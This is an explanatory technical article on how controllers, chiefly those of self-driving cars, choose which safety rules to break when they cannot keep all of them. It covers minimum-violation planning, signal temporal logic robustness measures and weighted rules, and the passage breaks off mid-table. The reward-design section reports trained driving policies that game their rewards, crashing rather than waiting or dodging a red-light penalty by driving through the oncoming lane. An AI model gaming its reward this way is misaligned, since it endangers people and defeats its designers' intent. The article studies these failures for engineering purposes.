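# How learned controllers should choose which safety rules to break when they cannot keep them all

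## Why can a controller be unable to keep all its safety rules?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. A self-driving car's controller takes in the car's speed, its position and sensor readings of its surroundings, and outputs a steering angle and a braking or throttle command, usually many times a second. Robot arms, drones and heating systems also have controllers. Engineers can write a controller by hand, either as a formula or as an optimisation problem that a computer solves at every step, or they can train one from data or by trial and error. A trained controller is called a learned controller, and it is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the learned mapping from observations to actions is usually called a "policy".

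A rule, or specification, is a requirement on the machine's behaviour over time, precise enough to check on a recording. It is checked against a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the machine passes through. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of an indoor robot that must survey every room, recharge between rounds, stay within wifi range and keep off an epoxy floor. A constraint is narrower than a rule. It is a mathematical condition on states or actions inside an optimisation problem, such as a steering angle of at most 30 degrees. Designers often give a controller a rule by translating it into constraints.

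A set of rules is infeasible when no action or plan available from the current state satisfies all of them. This can happen to a well-designed machine on an ordinary road, and the machine must still act.

### The broken-down vehicle

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle in its lane. The car must avoid collisions, make progress, and stay inside the lane boundaries. On an empty road it can follow all three rules, but here it can't make progress without either leaving the lane or hitting the vehicle.

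The example compares five trajectories. One ends in a collision. Another stays in the lane and hits nothing, but makes little progress. The other three pull out and pass the obstacle, but only one of them returns to the lane. Halder and colleagues rank collision avoidance above progress and progress above lane keeping, so the best trajectory is the one that passes and then returns. If lane keeping ranked above progress, the car should instead wait behind the obstacle, perhaps for a long time.

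The same conflict gets worse when the controller has less time to react. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) considers a car moving too fast to stop before an obstacle, so it must either hit the obstacle or cross a double solid line. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), a pedestrian walks into the lane, and the car cannot avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed all at once.

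### Where the conflicts come from

Other road users cause some conflicts. When a driver cuts in too closely, the car loses the following distance it had been keeping and breaks a rule for the next few seconds through no action of its own. Halder and colleagues list traffic violations by other road users as one cause, alongside overly restrictive specifications and incorrect assumptions. The broken-down vehicle arguably illustrates both of the last two. A rule that the car must always stay in its lane is too strict for real roads, and whoever wrote it assumed that the lane would be passable.

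A controller can be unable to keep all its safety rules because its designers overestimated or underestimated the disturbances it would face. Tumova and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that has to satisfy its specification in any current within an assumed bound. If the engineers set the bound too high, there may be no plan that works in the worst case. If they set it too low, the vehicle may fail catastrophically in a current stronger than they planned for.

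Then there is physics. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). At 15 metres from a wall the car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but braking can no longer save it. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, call this intrinsic infeasibility: the set of states that the rule permits includes some from which the actuators cannot keep the machine inside the set. In their simulation a point moves between two walls with limited acceleration, and from a bad enough starting speed it leaves the corridor even under maximum braking from the first instant. The repair is to redefine "safe" so that it takes in speed as well as position, and to permit only those states that leave room to brake. (Stronger brakes would also do.)

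Lin and colleagues distinguish this from what they call representational infeasibility, where the machine could stay safe but the formula that encodes the rule is too strict. Their formulas are control barrier functions, which yield inequalities limiting how fast a machine may approach the edge of its safe set. In one example, the inequality had no solution in parts of the safe set until they doubled a single coefficient, without changing the machine or the safe set. So when a controller reports that its constraints are infeasible, it may not have to break a rule, because a constraint may be badly written. Retuning can also wrongly suggest that the rules can all be kept. Between the two walls, changing a coefficient made the optimisation solvable again for a while, but the point still left the corridor.

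A controller may also be able to satisfy each constraint alone but not all of them together. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) points this out for a constraint on the machine's state and a constraint on its input. Xiao and colleagues report that the optimisation problems common in this kind of control easily become infeasible when limits on the control inputs are added to the safety requirements.

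Finally, Tumova and colleagues note that a robot's capabilities may change through failures. If a fault halves the braking power of the car above, its stopping distance goes from 25 metres to 50, and a following distance that was comfortable before the fault can become too short, even though the rules and the road haven't changed.

### Why not write down the exceptions?

Writing exceptions into the rules works for a handful of well-understood conflicts, and lawmakers often do it. For example, a car might be required to stay in its lane unless a stationary vehicle blocks it, and to keep out of the bike lane unless entering it prevents a crash. But Halder and colleagues, who use the bike lane as their example, judge that listing every combination of rules that might conflict is cumbersome and often intractable.

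A set of twenty rules has 1,048,555 subsets of two or more rules. Most of those subsets will never conflict, but someone has to work out which ones can, under what circumstances, and what the car should do in each case.

Whether an exception is right also depends on the circumstances. For example, a designer might let the car cross a double line to avoid an obstacle. Censi and colleagues change this scenario by putting an oncoming vehicle in the other lane. Crossing the line would now cause a different kind of collision, one for which the car would be at fault. Under the priorities they propose for this case, the car should hit the obstacle in its own lane instead, so the exception needs an exception of its own. Stating which rules matter more and letting the controller work out the consequences takes far fewer sentences, but it requires the designer to commit to priorities that will apply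 in situations nobody has examined.

### Hard and soft constraints

Control engineers have long set rough priorities by dividing constraints into hard ones, which must hold, and soft ones, which may be broken if necessary, at a penalty. Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, point out that this is a ranking with two levels, and that two are often too few. Their example is a car that should avoid collisions, stay on the road and obey the speed limit, in that order of importance. If only collision avoidance is hard, the ranking doesn't determine whether the car should leave the road or speed when it must do one of them. A designer can add numerical weights to the soft constraints, but this brings difficulties of its own. If all three constraints are hard, any conflict among them leaves the controller with no action it is allowed to take.

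Arnström and Garofalo use six priority levels in their driving demonstration. The top level limits the steering angle to 30 degrees, a mechanical limit that software cannot override. The second level limits the slip angles of the tyres, which the car could exceed only by risking a loss of control. The third is the edge of the road, and the last three are obstacles of differing importance. Xiao and colleagues similarly keep the vehicle's own limits hard and relax only the driving rules.

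The word "hard" thus covers two different kinds of constraint. A vehicle physically cannot exceed its steering limit. Collision avoidance is hard only where a designer has made it so, refusing to specify what should happen when it fails. That refusal is understandable, but the vehicle may still be unable to stop in time.

### The solver that fails and the network that always answers

What a controller does in an infeasible situation depends on how it works inside. An optimisation-based controller picks its action by solving

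$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}(x)} J(u, x),$$

where $x$ is the current state, $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is the set of actions that satisfy every constraint in that state, and $J$ is a cost such as energy use or distance from the planned path. The best-known type is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the machine to plan a short stretch ahead, applies the first action of the plan, and then plans again from wherever the machine has ended up.

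If the constraints conflict, $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is empty, so there is no minimum to find and the solver returns no action. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes this as a well-known limitation that leaves the controller unable to supply an input and requires an auxiliary controller to take over. Engineers should expect this whenever disturbances, estimation errors or a mismatch between the model and the plant push the system into a state the constraints did not allow for.

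The usual remedy is to soften the constraints by allowing slack (a deliberate loosening) and adding a penalty for it to the cost function. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (2026), a study of building control, describes how this works. The controller minimises the ordinary cost plus $\rho$ times the amount of violation. If the penalty grows linearly with the violation and $\rho$ exceeds a certain threshold, the solution is exactly the one the hard constraints would have given, provided one exists. If none exists, the controller still returns an action, and as $\rho$ grows that action approaches the one with the least violation. An engineer can see afterwards how far the controller loosened each constraint.

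A neural network outputs a steering angle in front of the broken-down vehicle just as it does on an empty road, and unless someone has added a separate check, nothing in the output distinguishes the two situations. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a network approximating an optimisation-based controller generally loses the guarantee that the constraints hold, and tries to recover guarantees by bounding the approximation error. *Firing Rate Neural Network Implementations of Model Predictive Control* (2026) warns that a network implementing such a controller may behave unexpectedly if the underlying optimisation problem becomes infeasible, and suggests slack variables as one remedy.

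A learned controller always makes some trade-off between its rules, even if nobody chose it. In reinforcement learning, the trade-off comes largely from the reward, the score that training tries to maximise. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a typical reward, which adds up weighted terms for safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort. It draws the weights at random for each simulated driver and feeds them to the policy as an input, which makes the trade-off adjustable. But it is still hard to predict from the weights what the car will do when two rules conflict.

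*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a case much like the running scenario. An agent that loses a little reward for every moment without progress may crash into an obstacle rather than wait behind it, because a long enough wait loses more reward than the crash. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for a collision and 0.1 points for each second of standing still. If later rewards are not discounted, a 100-second wait is penalized as much as a collision. The two penalties therefore amount to a rule that permits a crash to avoid a longer wait, which nobody would write down as a rule.

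*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used nine reward functions from published research to score a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American teenager before staying parked scored higher than driving. One of the nine came from a racing game, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standards of real roads. That excuse doesn't apply to the other eight, though I doubt that any of their designers would have endorsed the trade-off if they had seen it.

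Newer systems still behave unexpectedly. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained by driving among simulated cars, with a penalty for running red lights. The policies learned to avoid the penalty by crossing through the oncoming lane.

Training data can also determine how a controller trades safety against completing its route, even when nobody has stated a priority between them. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) compares policies trained on different sets of recorded driving. Policies trained on more random data tended to complete more of their routes and collide more often in dangerous situations, while those trained on more monotonous data were cautious.

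### Giving up as little as possible

When a system cannot do everything required of it, it should ideally give up the least important things, and no more of them than necessary. Engineers call this graceful degradation. The idea is older than learned controllers. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) credits Shelton, Koopman and Nace with a framework in which a system sheds non-critical functions to preserve critical ones. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists measures such as lowering the speed, restricting the workspace or disabling a skill that depends on a faulty sensor. It adds that this reduced mode is more than poor performance in normal operation, so it needs explicit limits of its own.

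Minimum-violation planning applies the same idea to choosing a single plan. The planner looks for the trajectory with the least bad violations, given the size of each violation and the priority of each rule. Halder and colleagues write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. They measure the size of a violation with a score called robustness, and compare trajectories lexicographically, starting with the most important rule. Censi and colleagues go further and drop the concept of infeasibility. They rank every outcome, including the terrible ones, because some outcome will occur whatever a moving car does.

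In Halder and colleagues' framework, an ordinary planner first tries to keep all the rules. If it fails, a second component may try to repair its plan. The framework uses the minimum-violation planner only if there is still no plan that keeps all the rules. Because the minimum-violation plan breaks rules on purpose, a human operator or an automated check should approve it before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car falls back on a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

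## How is the size of a violation measured?

A planner that must break a rule has to compare how badly each plan would break it, so a yes-or-no check is not enough. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give the example of a rule that a quantity must stay below a limit. A value barely over the limit and one far beyond it both break the rule, but a slight adjustment would fix only the smaller violation.

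Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common choice for measuring violations because every rule written in it has a score, called its robustness. The score is positive when a trajectory keeps the rule and negative when it breaks the rule, and its size shows by how much. The many proposed ways of computing robustness mostly give the same answer on whether a trajectory keeps a rule, but they often differ on which of two violations is worse. A planner that can't keep every rule depends on that comparison.

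### Rules in signal temporal logic

The smallest part of an STL rule is a predicate, a condition of the form $p \ge 0$, where $p$ is a number computed from the trajectory. For "at least 2 metres from the nearest obstacle", $p$ is the distance in metres minus 2. Designers build larger rules from predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with three operators that refer to time:

- **Always**, $G_I\,\varphi$: the condition $\varphi$ holds at every moment in the time interval $I$.
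- **Eventually**, $F_I\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at some moment in $I$.
- **Until**, $\varphi_1\,U_I\,\varphi_2$: $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment in $I$, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every moment before that.

In this notation, Halder and colleagues write the three rules in the broken-down vehicle example as "always not in collision" for collision avoidance, "eventually make progress" for progress, and "always inside the left boundary and inside the right boundary" for lane keeping. The same operators can express conditional rules, since "if A then B" means "not A, or B". For example, one of the twelve rules in their larger driving experiment requires the car to move aside and slow down whenever an ambulance is close.

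### The standard score

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) develops this idea for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. It defines a signal's robustness as the largest disturbance the signal can tolerate without changing whether it keeps the rule. In one example, the rule is that a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Two signals keep this rule, but one does so by such a narrow margin that a little random noise makes it fail.

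Computing that tolerance directly would mean searching through all possible signals. A recursive calculation is much cheaper. Donzé and Maler restated it for STL, and it is now the standard score, usually called space robustness:

| Rule | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| predicate $p \ge 0$ | the value of $p$ at time $t$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho_\varphi(t)$ |
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | $\min(\rho_{\varphi_1}(t),\ \rho_{\varphi_2}(t))$ |
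| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | $\max(\rho_{\varphi_1}(t),\ \rho_{\varphi_2}(t))$ |
| always $\varphi$ in $I$ | $\min_{t' \in t+I}\ \rho_\varphi(t')$ |
| eventually $\varphi$ in $I$ | $\max_{t' \in t+I}\ \rho_\varphi(t')$ |
| $\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$ in $I$ | $\max_{t' \in t+I}\ \min\big(\rho_{\varphi_2}(t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,t')} \rho_{\varphi_1}(t'')\big)$ |

"And" takes the minimum of its requirements' scores because all of them must hold. "Always" also takes the minimum because it is an "and" over moments in time. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because they need only one success.

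Suppose a car measures its gap to the nearest obstacle once a second and gets 4, 3, 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 6 metres. For the rule "always keep at least 2 metres", the predicate values are 2, 1, −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 4. The minimum is −0.5, so the car breaks the rule by half a metre. For "eventually reach a gap of 5 metres", the values are −1, −2, −3.5, −2.5, −1 and 1, and the maximum is 1. Joining the two rules with "and" gives a score of −0.5, the smaller of the two results.

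Scoring "keep at least 2 metres until the gap reaches 5 metres" takes one more step. The gap reaches 5 metres only at the last measurement, where the second condition scores 1. The first condition's worst earlier score is −0.5, so the last measurement contributes the lower of the two, −0.5. Every other measurement contributes −1 or less. The rule's score is the maximum of these contributions, −0.5.

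Donzé and Maler state that if a signal has robustness $r$, any signal whose predicate values differ from it by less than $|r|$ at every moment gets the same verdict. A score of −0.5 therefore means that repairing the plan takes a change of at least half a metre, though a change of that size may not be enough. Fainekos and Pappas show that the recursive score may underestimate the true tolerance. For example, if a robot must stay at least 2 metres from a wall and also at most 1 metre from it, then at 1.5 metres it scores −0.5, which looks like a near miss even though no position satisfies both rules.

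Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that a trajectory can keep an "always" rule at every sample and break it in between. A car at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres between samples taken 0.2 seconds apart. A positive robustness score at the samples guarantees that the rule also holds between them if the signal cannot change by more than that score before the next sample. Fainekos and Pappas work out when this argument holds.

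### From a score to a cost

A planner that minimises violations has no use for the positive part of the score. Once the car is safely inside its lane, being further inside should not compensate for breaking some other rule. Halder and colleagues therefore define the violation cost of a rule as the negative part of its robustness at the start of the plan:

$$c_\varphi(y) = -\min\big(0,\ \rho_\varphi(y, 0)\big).$$

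Here $y$ is the trajectory. A score of −0.5 becomes a cost of 0.5, and any score of zero or more becomes a cost of zero.

Penalising violations by their robustness score only works if the sign of the score is reliable. A robustness measure is sound if a score of zero or more guarantees that the trajectory keeps the rule. Every violation is then penalised, whereas an unsound measure may let the planner break a rule without penalty. A measure is reverse sound if a negative score guarantees that the trajectory breaks the rule. If a sound measure lacks this property, it may penalise trajectories that keep the rule, and the planner may avoid some good plans. Halder and colleagues require soundness and treat reverse soundness as desirable.

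### Why the minimum is a poor guide to trade-offs

Space robustness is both sound and reverse sound, but it depends on a single moment, a property Uzun and Açıkmeşe call locality. In Tumova and colleagues' indoor-robot example, a robot that leaves wifi range is scored by how far out of range it gets, however long it stays out.

For a car, this means that a brief lane departure and a long one get the same score if the car moves equally far over the line. Halder and colleagues show this with two of the trajectories that pass the broken-down vehicle. One returns to the lane and the other doesn't, but their lane-keeping scores are equal because both move equally far over the line.

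The consequences are worse once the car is outside its lane. Its current position then limits the score of every plan, because a plan can't change where the car is now. If the car is at its furthest point from the lane, turning back at once scores the same as driving on alongside the lane, so this rule doesn't favor returning.

Taking the minimum can also hide the violation of a whole rule. If a plan breaks one rule by 3 metres and another by 0.8 metres, their conjunction scores −3, and it would still score −3 if the plan kept the second rule perfectly. Uzun and Açıkmeşe call this masking. Scoring each rule separately, as Halder and colleagues do, prevents masking between rules but not within a rule. Their collision rule is a conjunction over all obstacles, so under the standard score, hitting two obstacles counts the same as hitting the worse one alone.

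### Measuring time instead

Donzé and Maler recognised the problem in 2010. They drew three signals that all satisfy "eventually positive" to the same degree, although one stays positive for most of the interval, one has only a brief spike, and one turns positive just before the deadline. Their answer was time robustness. For each predicate at each moment, it counts how long the current truth value lasts, looking either backwards or forwards. The count is positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The usual minimum and maximum then combine the counts. The result shows how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. (Donzé and Maler call the forward-looking version "right" time robustness, while Halder and colleagues call it "left-time", presumably because it concerns shifts to the left.)

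Time robustness does not account for the depth of a violation. If two cars cross a line for three seconds, one by 10 centimetres and the other by 2 metres, they get the same score. On sampled data, the formula Halder and colleagues give also assigns a duration of zero steps to a violation that lasts one sample, so that violation is not penalised.

Time robustness can also miss differences in duration, because it still takes a minimum over the counts. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) compares two signals that must stay above a threshold from time 15 to time 60. Both break the rule, but one spends longer in the permitted region. They get the same score because they have the same worst stretch. Adding a second task, which one signal completes and the other narrowly fails, leaves both scores unchanged.

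Averaging the time scores doesn't fix this. Buyukkocak and Aksaray describe a signal that leaves its region shortly before the deadline and never returns. The forward count then runs to the end of the mission, so a longer mission makes the violation look worse even though the signal did nothing different while the rule applied. They propose instead measuring how far the rule's time windows would have to stretch or shrink.

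Donzé and Maler also combined space and time in a measure called space-time robustness, which gives the length of time a signal maintains each possible margin. The result is a trade-off curve, but a planner that minimises an objective function needs a single number. Halder and colleagues know of no work that optimises space-time robustness directly.

### Smoothing and averaging

Some alternatives began as a fix for a computational problem. Many solvers improve a plan by following gradients, and the gradient of a minimum depends only on the worst sample. A smooth approximation replaces the minimum of the scores $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_z$ with

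$$-\frac{1}{\nu}\log\sum_{i=1}^{z} e^{-\nu\kappa_i},$$

which approaches the true minimum as $\nu$ grows. This expression is never above the minimum, so it is sound, but it isn't reverse sound. Halder and colleagues use $\nu = 10$ and plans of 16 samples. With those settings, a car that stays exactly 0.2 metres inside its lane throughout scores about −0.08, and the planner penalises it for a violation that never happens.

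Averaging spreads the score over all the samples. *Robust Motion Planning employing Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann, 2017) introduced an early measure of this type, Discrete Average Space Robustness, for use with model predictive control. A plain average would be unsafe as a violation measure, because good moments can cancel out bad ones. For example, if a car is 0.5 metres inside its lane at seven samples and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 metres outside it at the other three, its average margin is +0.19 metres, which would count as keeping the rule. Uzun and Açıkmeşe note that some averaging measures need extra constraints to be sound.

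A common solution is to count every satisfied sample as zero whenever there is a violation, and then average the results. The duration-severity and arithmetic-geometric mean measures both do this. The power mean generalises the method by raising each shortfall to a power before averaging and then taking the root, so higher powers give deep violations more weight. When the power is 1, all three measures assign the same size to a violation of a simple "always" rule.

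Uzun and Açıkmeşe use a generalised-mean measure that is smooth and also gets the sign exactly right. For $n$ scores $y_i$ and a small positive constant $c$, their version of "and" is

$$h(y) = \Big(c^n + \prod_{i=1}^{n} \max(0, y_i)^2\Big)^{\frac{1}{2n}} - \Big(c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(0, y_i)^2\Big)^{\frac{1}{2}}.$$

If all the scores are positive, the second term reduces to $\sqrt{c}$ and the first is larger than $\sqrt{c}$, so the result is positive. A single negative score makes the product zero, which reduces the first term to $\sqrt{c}$. The second term is then larger, so the result is negative. When $c$ is very small, the result for a violation is about minus the root mean square of the shortfalls. Every violated sample affects this value, so a solver gets a useful gradient from all of them.

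### Where averaging hides a severe violation

Averaging works well across time but badly across different requirements. Halder and colleagues take two requirements joined by "and", one broken with a score of −100 and the other barely kept with a score of +0.1. The power mean with a power of 1 counts the kept requirement as zero and gives

$$-\frac{100 + 0}{2} = -50.$$

The combined score of −50 is half as bad as the violation that produced it, and a reader can't tell from it whether one requirement failed badly or both failed moderately. The experiments use a power of 2, which would give about −71 here.

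The dilution gets worse as the number of requirements grows. If nine requirements are kept and the tenth scores −100, the power-1 mean is −10. A collision rule that covers every obstacle in the scene has this form. With twenty obstacles, hitting one would score a twentieth as badly as it would if that obstacle were alone. Adding a few parked cars on the far side of the road would therefore make the same crash score as less severe, which doesn't happen with the standard minimum.

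### Combining depth and duration in the predicate

Halder and colleagues respond by leaving the standard minimum and maximum alone and changing the score of the individual predicate. Their space-left-time measure is, for a predicate with value $p(k)$ at time step $k$,

$$\varrho(k) = \operatorname{sgn}(p(k))\ \max_{\tau}\ \big(\tau + |p(k+\tau)|\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a whole number of steps, and the maximum covers only those steps up to which the predicate has kept the same sign, within the planning horizon. From any moment of violation, the formula looks ahead to the end of that violation and finds the step where elapsed time plus depth is greatest. The measure is sound and reverse sound.

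The table applies the measures to three invented drives of ten samples each. In the first, the car from the averaging example leaves its lane once, for three samples. In the second, it stays out for seven samples, with shortfalls of 0.4 at the first and last of these and 0.8 at the five between. In the third, it makes the same departure as in the first drive, but twice. At all other samples the car is 0.5 metres inside the lane.

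| Measure | One short departure | One long departure | Two short departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Left-time | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Smooth ($\nu = 10$) | −0.80 | −0.96 | −0.87 |
| Duration (share of samples outside) | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.60 |
| Duration-severity | −0.16 | −0.48 | −0.32 |
| Power mean (power 2) | −0.31 | −0.59 | −0.44 |
| Space-left-time | −2.4 | −6.4 | −2.4 |

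Space-left-time clearly separates the short departure from the long one, but it gives one short departure the same score as two because it takes a minimum over the whole trajectory, which counts only the worst episode. The averaging measures do reflect repetition. A designer who cares about repeated violations may prefer to average over time and keep the minimum for "and", although Halder and colleagues don't test that combination.

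Adding steps to metres also requires a weight to convert between them. Halder and colleagues call this weight $w$ and set it to 15 for every predicate in their driving experiments. Such a weight can greatly change how violations compare. If each metre of depth counts as much as 15 steps in the invented drives, the short departure scores −13 and the long one −17. The long departure is now only about 30% worse than the short one, where before it was more than two and a half times as bad.

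### How the measures compare in practice

Halder and colleagues compared eleven measures, starting with the broken-down vehicle. They drew 21 trajectories by hand at each of two moments, one when the car was still in its lane and one when it had already left, and checked whether each measure gave different manoeuvres different scores. At the later moment, space robustness gave the same value to all eleven trajectories that turned back towards the lane. Combined-time robustness, which measures both backwards and forwards in time, could distinguish only the three in which the car got completely back into the lane. The smooth measure gave nearly identical scores to nine of the 21. Power mean, duration-severity and space-left-time separated the trajectories well at both moments.

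The planner then drove a car through a simulated intersection, where an ambulance approached from behind and the car had to move aside. With combined-time robustness, the car drove off the road and never returned to its lane. With all the other measures, it returned, though under space robustness the lane-keeping score stayed negative after the car had left the lane. With space-left-time, the car returned quickly, and the score stayed positive from planning step 45 of 70 onward.

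The better measures cost little extra computing time. These are averages over 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios:

| Measure | Scoring the lane rule once (microseconds) | Full planning step (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.87 | 355.4 |
| Duration-severity | 0.89 | 355.9 |
| Smooth | 1.02 | 359.9 |
| Power mean | 1.05 | 366.8 |
| Left-time | 1.60 | 377.0 |
| Space-left-time | 1.64 | 377.0 |

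Space-left-time takes nearly twice as long to compute as space robustness, but it lengthens the whole planning step by only about 6%, because most of that step is spent on other calculations.

The comparison is good evidence against using pure space or pure time robustness to choose between violations. It is weaker evidence for choosing space-left-time over duration-severity or the power mean, which did about as well in both driving tests. The case for space-left-time rests mainly on the −100 example. Halder and colleagues used the 1,750 scenarios only to test speed. They did not compare the quality of the resulting trajectories because, they say, it depends heavily on the parameters and rules chosen.

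### Metres, seconds and harm

Robustness has the same units as its predicate, so it is in metres for a following-distance rule and in metres per second or kilometres per hour for a speed limit. Suppose a car is 3 metres too close to the car ahead and 5 km/h over the limit, and one rule covers both requirements. With speed in kilometres per hour, the scores are −3 for distance and −5 for speed, so speeding determines the result. With speed in metres per second, the speed score is about −1.4, so following distance determines the result, even though the car's behaviour is the same.

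Designers can convert each quantity to a fraction of a reference value, such as the required distance or the speed limit. The reference values then determine how many metres are worth one kilometre per hour, so choosing them is much like choosing numerical weights for the rules. Ranking the rules and comparing them one at a time avoids most of this, but Halder and colleagues still have to set an upper cost bound for each rule by hand, because they sort violations into a limited number of size classes and the predicates have very different ranges. They leave automatic normalisation to future work. Their space-left-time measure also mixes units within a single rule. It counts time in steps, so halving the step length roughly doubles the duration term unless someone adjusts $w$. Using the same $w$ for every predicate also weights a metre of lane departure the same as a metre per second of speeding.

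Even with consistent units, robustness measures how far a trajectory is from keeping a rule, which can be very different from how much harm the violation does. A car 0.8 metres over the line gets the same lane-keeping score whether it has strayed onto an empty shoulder or into the path of a lorry. If a collision predicate measures the overlap between two shapes, a 10-centimetre overlap with a pedestrian at 50 km/h counts the same as one with a plastic bollard at 5 km/h.

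STL predicates can express criticality, risk or comfort as well as distance, as Halder and colleagues mention. A designer could score a collision by the car's kinetic energy at impact, which would make the crash at 50 km/h a hundred times as bad as the one at 5 km/h. That score still wouldn't distinguish a pedestrian from a bollard unless the designer added a term for who or what the car hits.

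## What do numerical weights on rules do, and where do they fail?

Once every rule has a violation cost, a planner still has to compare a plan that breaks one rule with a plan that breaks another. A widely used method is to multiply each cost by a weight and add up the results:

$$J(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, c_i(y).$$

Here $c_i(y)$ is the violation cost of rule $i$ on trajectory $y$, and $w_i$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total.

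Numerical weights act as exchange rates between rule violations. If collision has a weight of 10 and lane keeping a weight of 1, with both costs in metres, the planner will leave the lane by up to 10 metres to avoid 1 metre of overlap with an obstacle. Halder and colleagues warn that people easily misinterpret weights. The meaning of the 10 depends on the units of the two costs, but a designer may read it as "collisions matter ten times as much".

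### Weights inside the formula

*Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2020) puts the weights inside the rule. Weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) attaches a positive weight to each part of an "and" or an "or", and to each moment covered by an "always" or an "eventually". The weights change a trajectory's score but not whether it keeps the formula.

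The simplest way to compute the score appears in Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. It is the standard robustness calculation with each score multiplied by its weight:

| Rule | Weighted robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | $\min(w_1 r_{\varphi_1}(t),\ w_2 r_{\varphi_2}(t))$ |
| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | $\max(w_1 r_{\varphi_1}(t),\ w_2 r_{\varphi_2}(t))$ |
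| always $\varphi$ in $I$ | $\min_{t' \in I}\ w_{t'}\, r_\varphi(t+t')$ |
| eventually $\varphi$ in $I$ | $\max_{t' \in I}\ w_{t'}\, r_\varphi(t+t')$ |

Weights on time samples express preferences about timing. Under standard robustness, a robot that reaches its goal at the second of six samples scores the same as one that reaches it at the sixth. Larger weights on the early samples give the earlier arrival a higher score.

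Mehdipour and colleagues' original version is slightly more complicated. It first divides each weight by the sum of the weights, giving $\bar p_i$, and then scores an "and" as

$$\min_i \begin{cases} \bar p_i\, r_i & \text{if } r_i < 0,\\ (1-\bar p_i)\, r_i & \text{if } r_i \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

The difference matters when a car can keep all its rules. Suppose a car passes an obstacle within its lane and has 1.1 metres of spare room to split between the obstacle and the lane line. The obstacle rule has a weight of 10 and the lane rule a weight of 1. Under the simple version, the car scores best by leaving 0.1 metres beside the obstacle and 1 metre beside the line, because the weight makes the small margin at the obstacle count for more. Under the original version, it scores best by leaving 1 metre beside the obstacle and 0.1 metres beside the line. A planner that discards positive scores,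 like Halder and colleagues', avoids the problem but scores the two positions equally.

### What weights cannot change

Before taking the minimum or maximum, both forms of WSTL only multiply the scores by positive weights, which doesn't change their signs. A trajectory with positive robustness therefore keeps a positive score, and one with negative robustness keeps a negative score, so no choice of positive weights can rank a trajectory that violates the formula higher than one that satisfies it.

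This guarantee is useful when the weights come from an unreliable source. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) rely on it when they learn weights from people's preferences, since some people may prefer unsafe driving.

The weights must be positive. Cardona Calderon (2025), in *Formal Methods for Multi-Robot Systems*, shows that a weight of zero doesn't switch a rule off. If a trajectory keeps three rules joined by "and" but one of them has a weight of zero, the combined score is zero and no longer indicates that the trajectory keeps the rules.

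With weights, the score also no longer measures how large a disturbance a trajectory can tolerate. In one of Cardona Calderon's examples, a signal must stay at or above 0 (weight 2) and at or below 5 (weight 1). A signal at 1 gets a weighted score of 2, but a drop of slightly more than 1 breaks the rule.

A controller needs priorities when every available plan breaks the formula. Every plan then has a negative score, so the guarantee about signs does not help the controller choose between them. The weights and the sizes of the violations determine the order.

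### A small collision against a large lane departure

Take the weights of 10 for collision and 1 for lane keeping again, and compare three plans:

| Plan | Collision violation | Lane violation | WSTL score | Weighted sum of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 1.9 |

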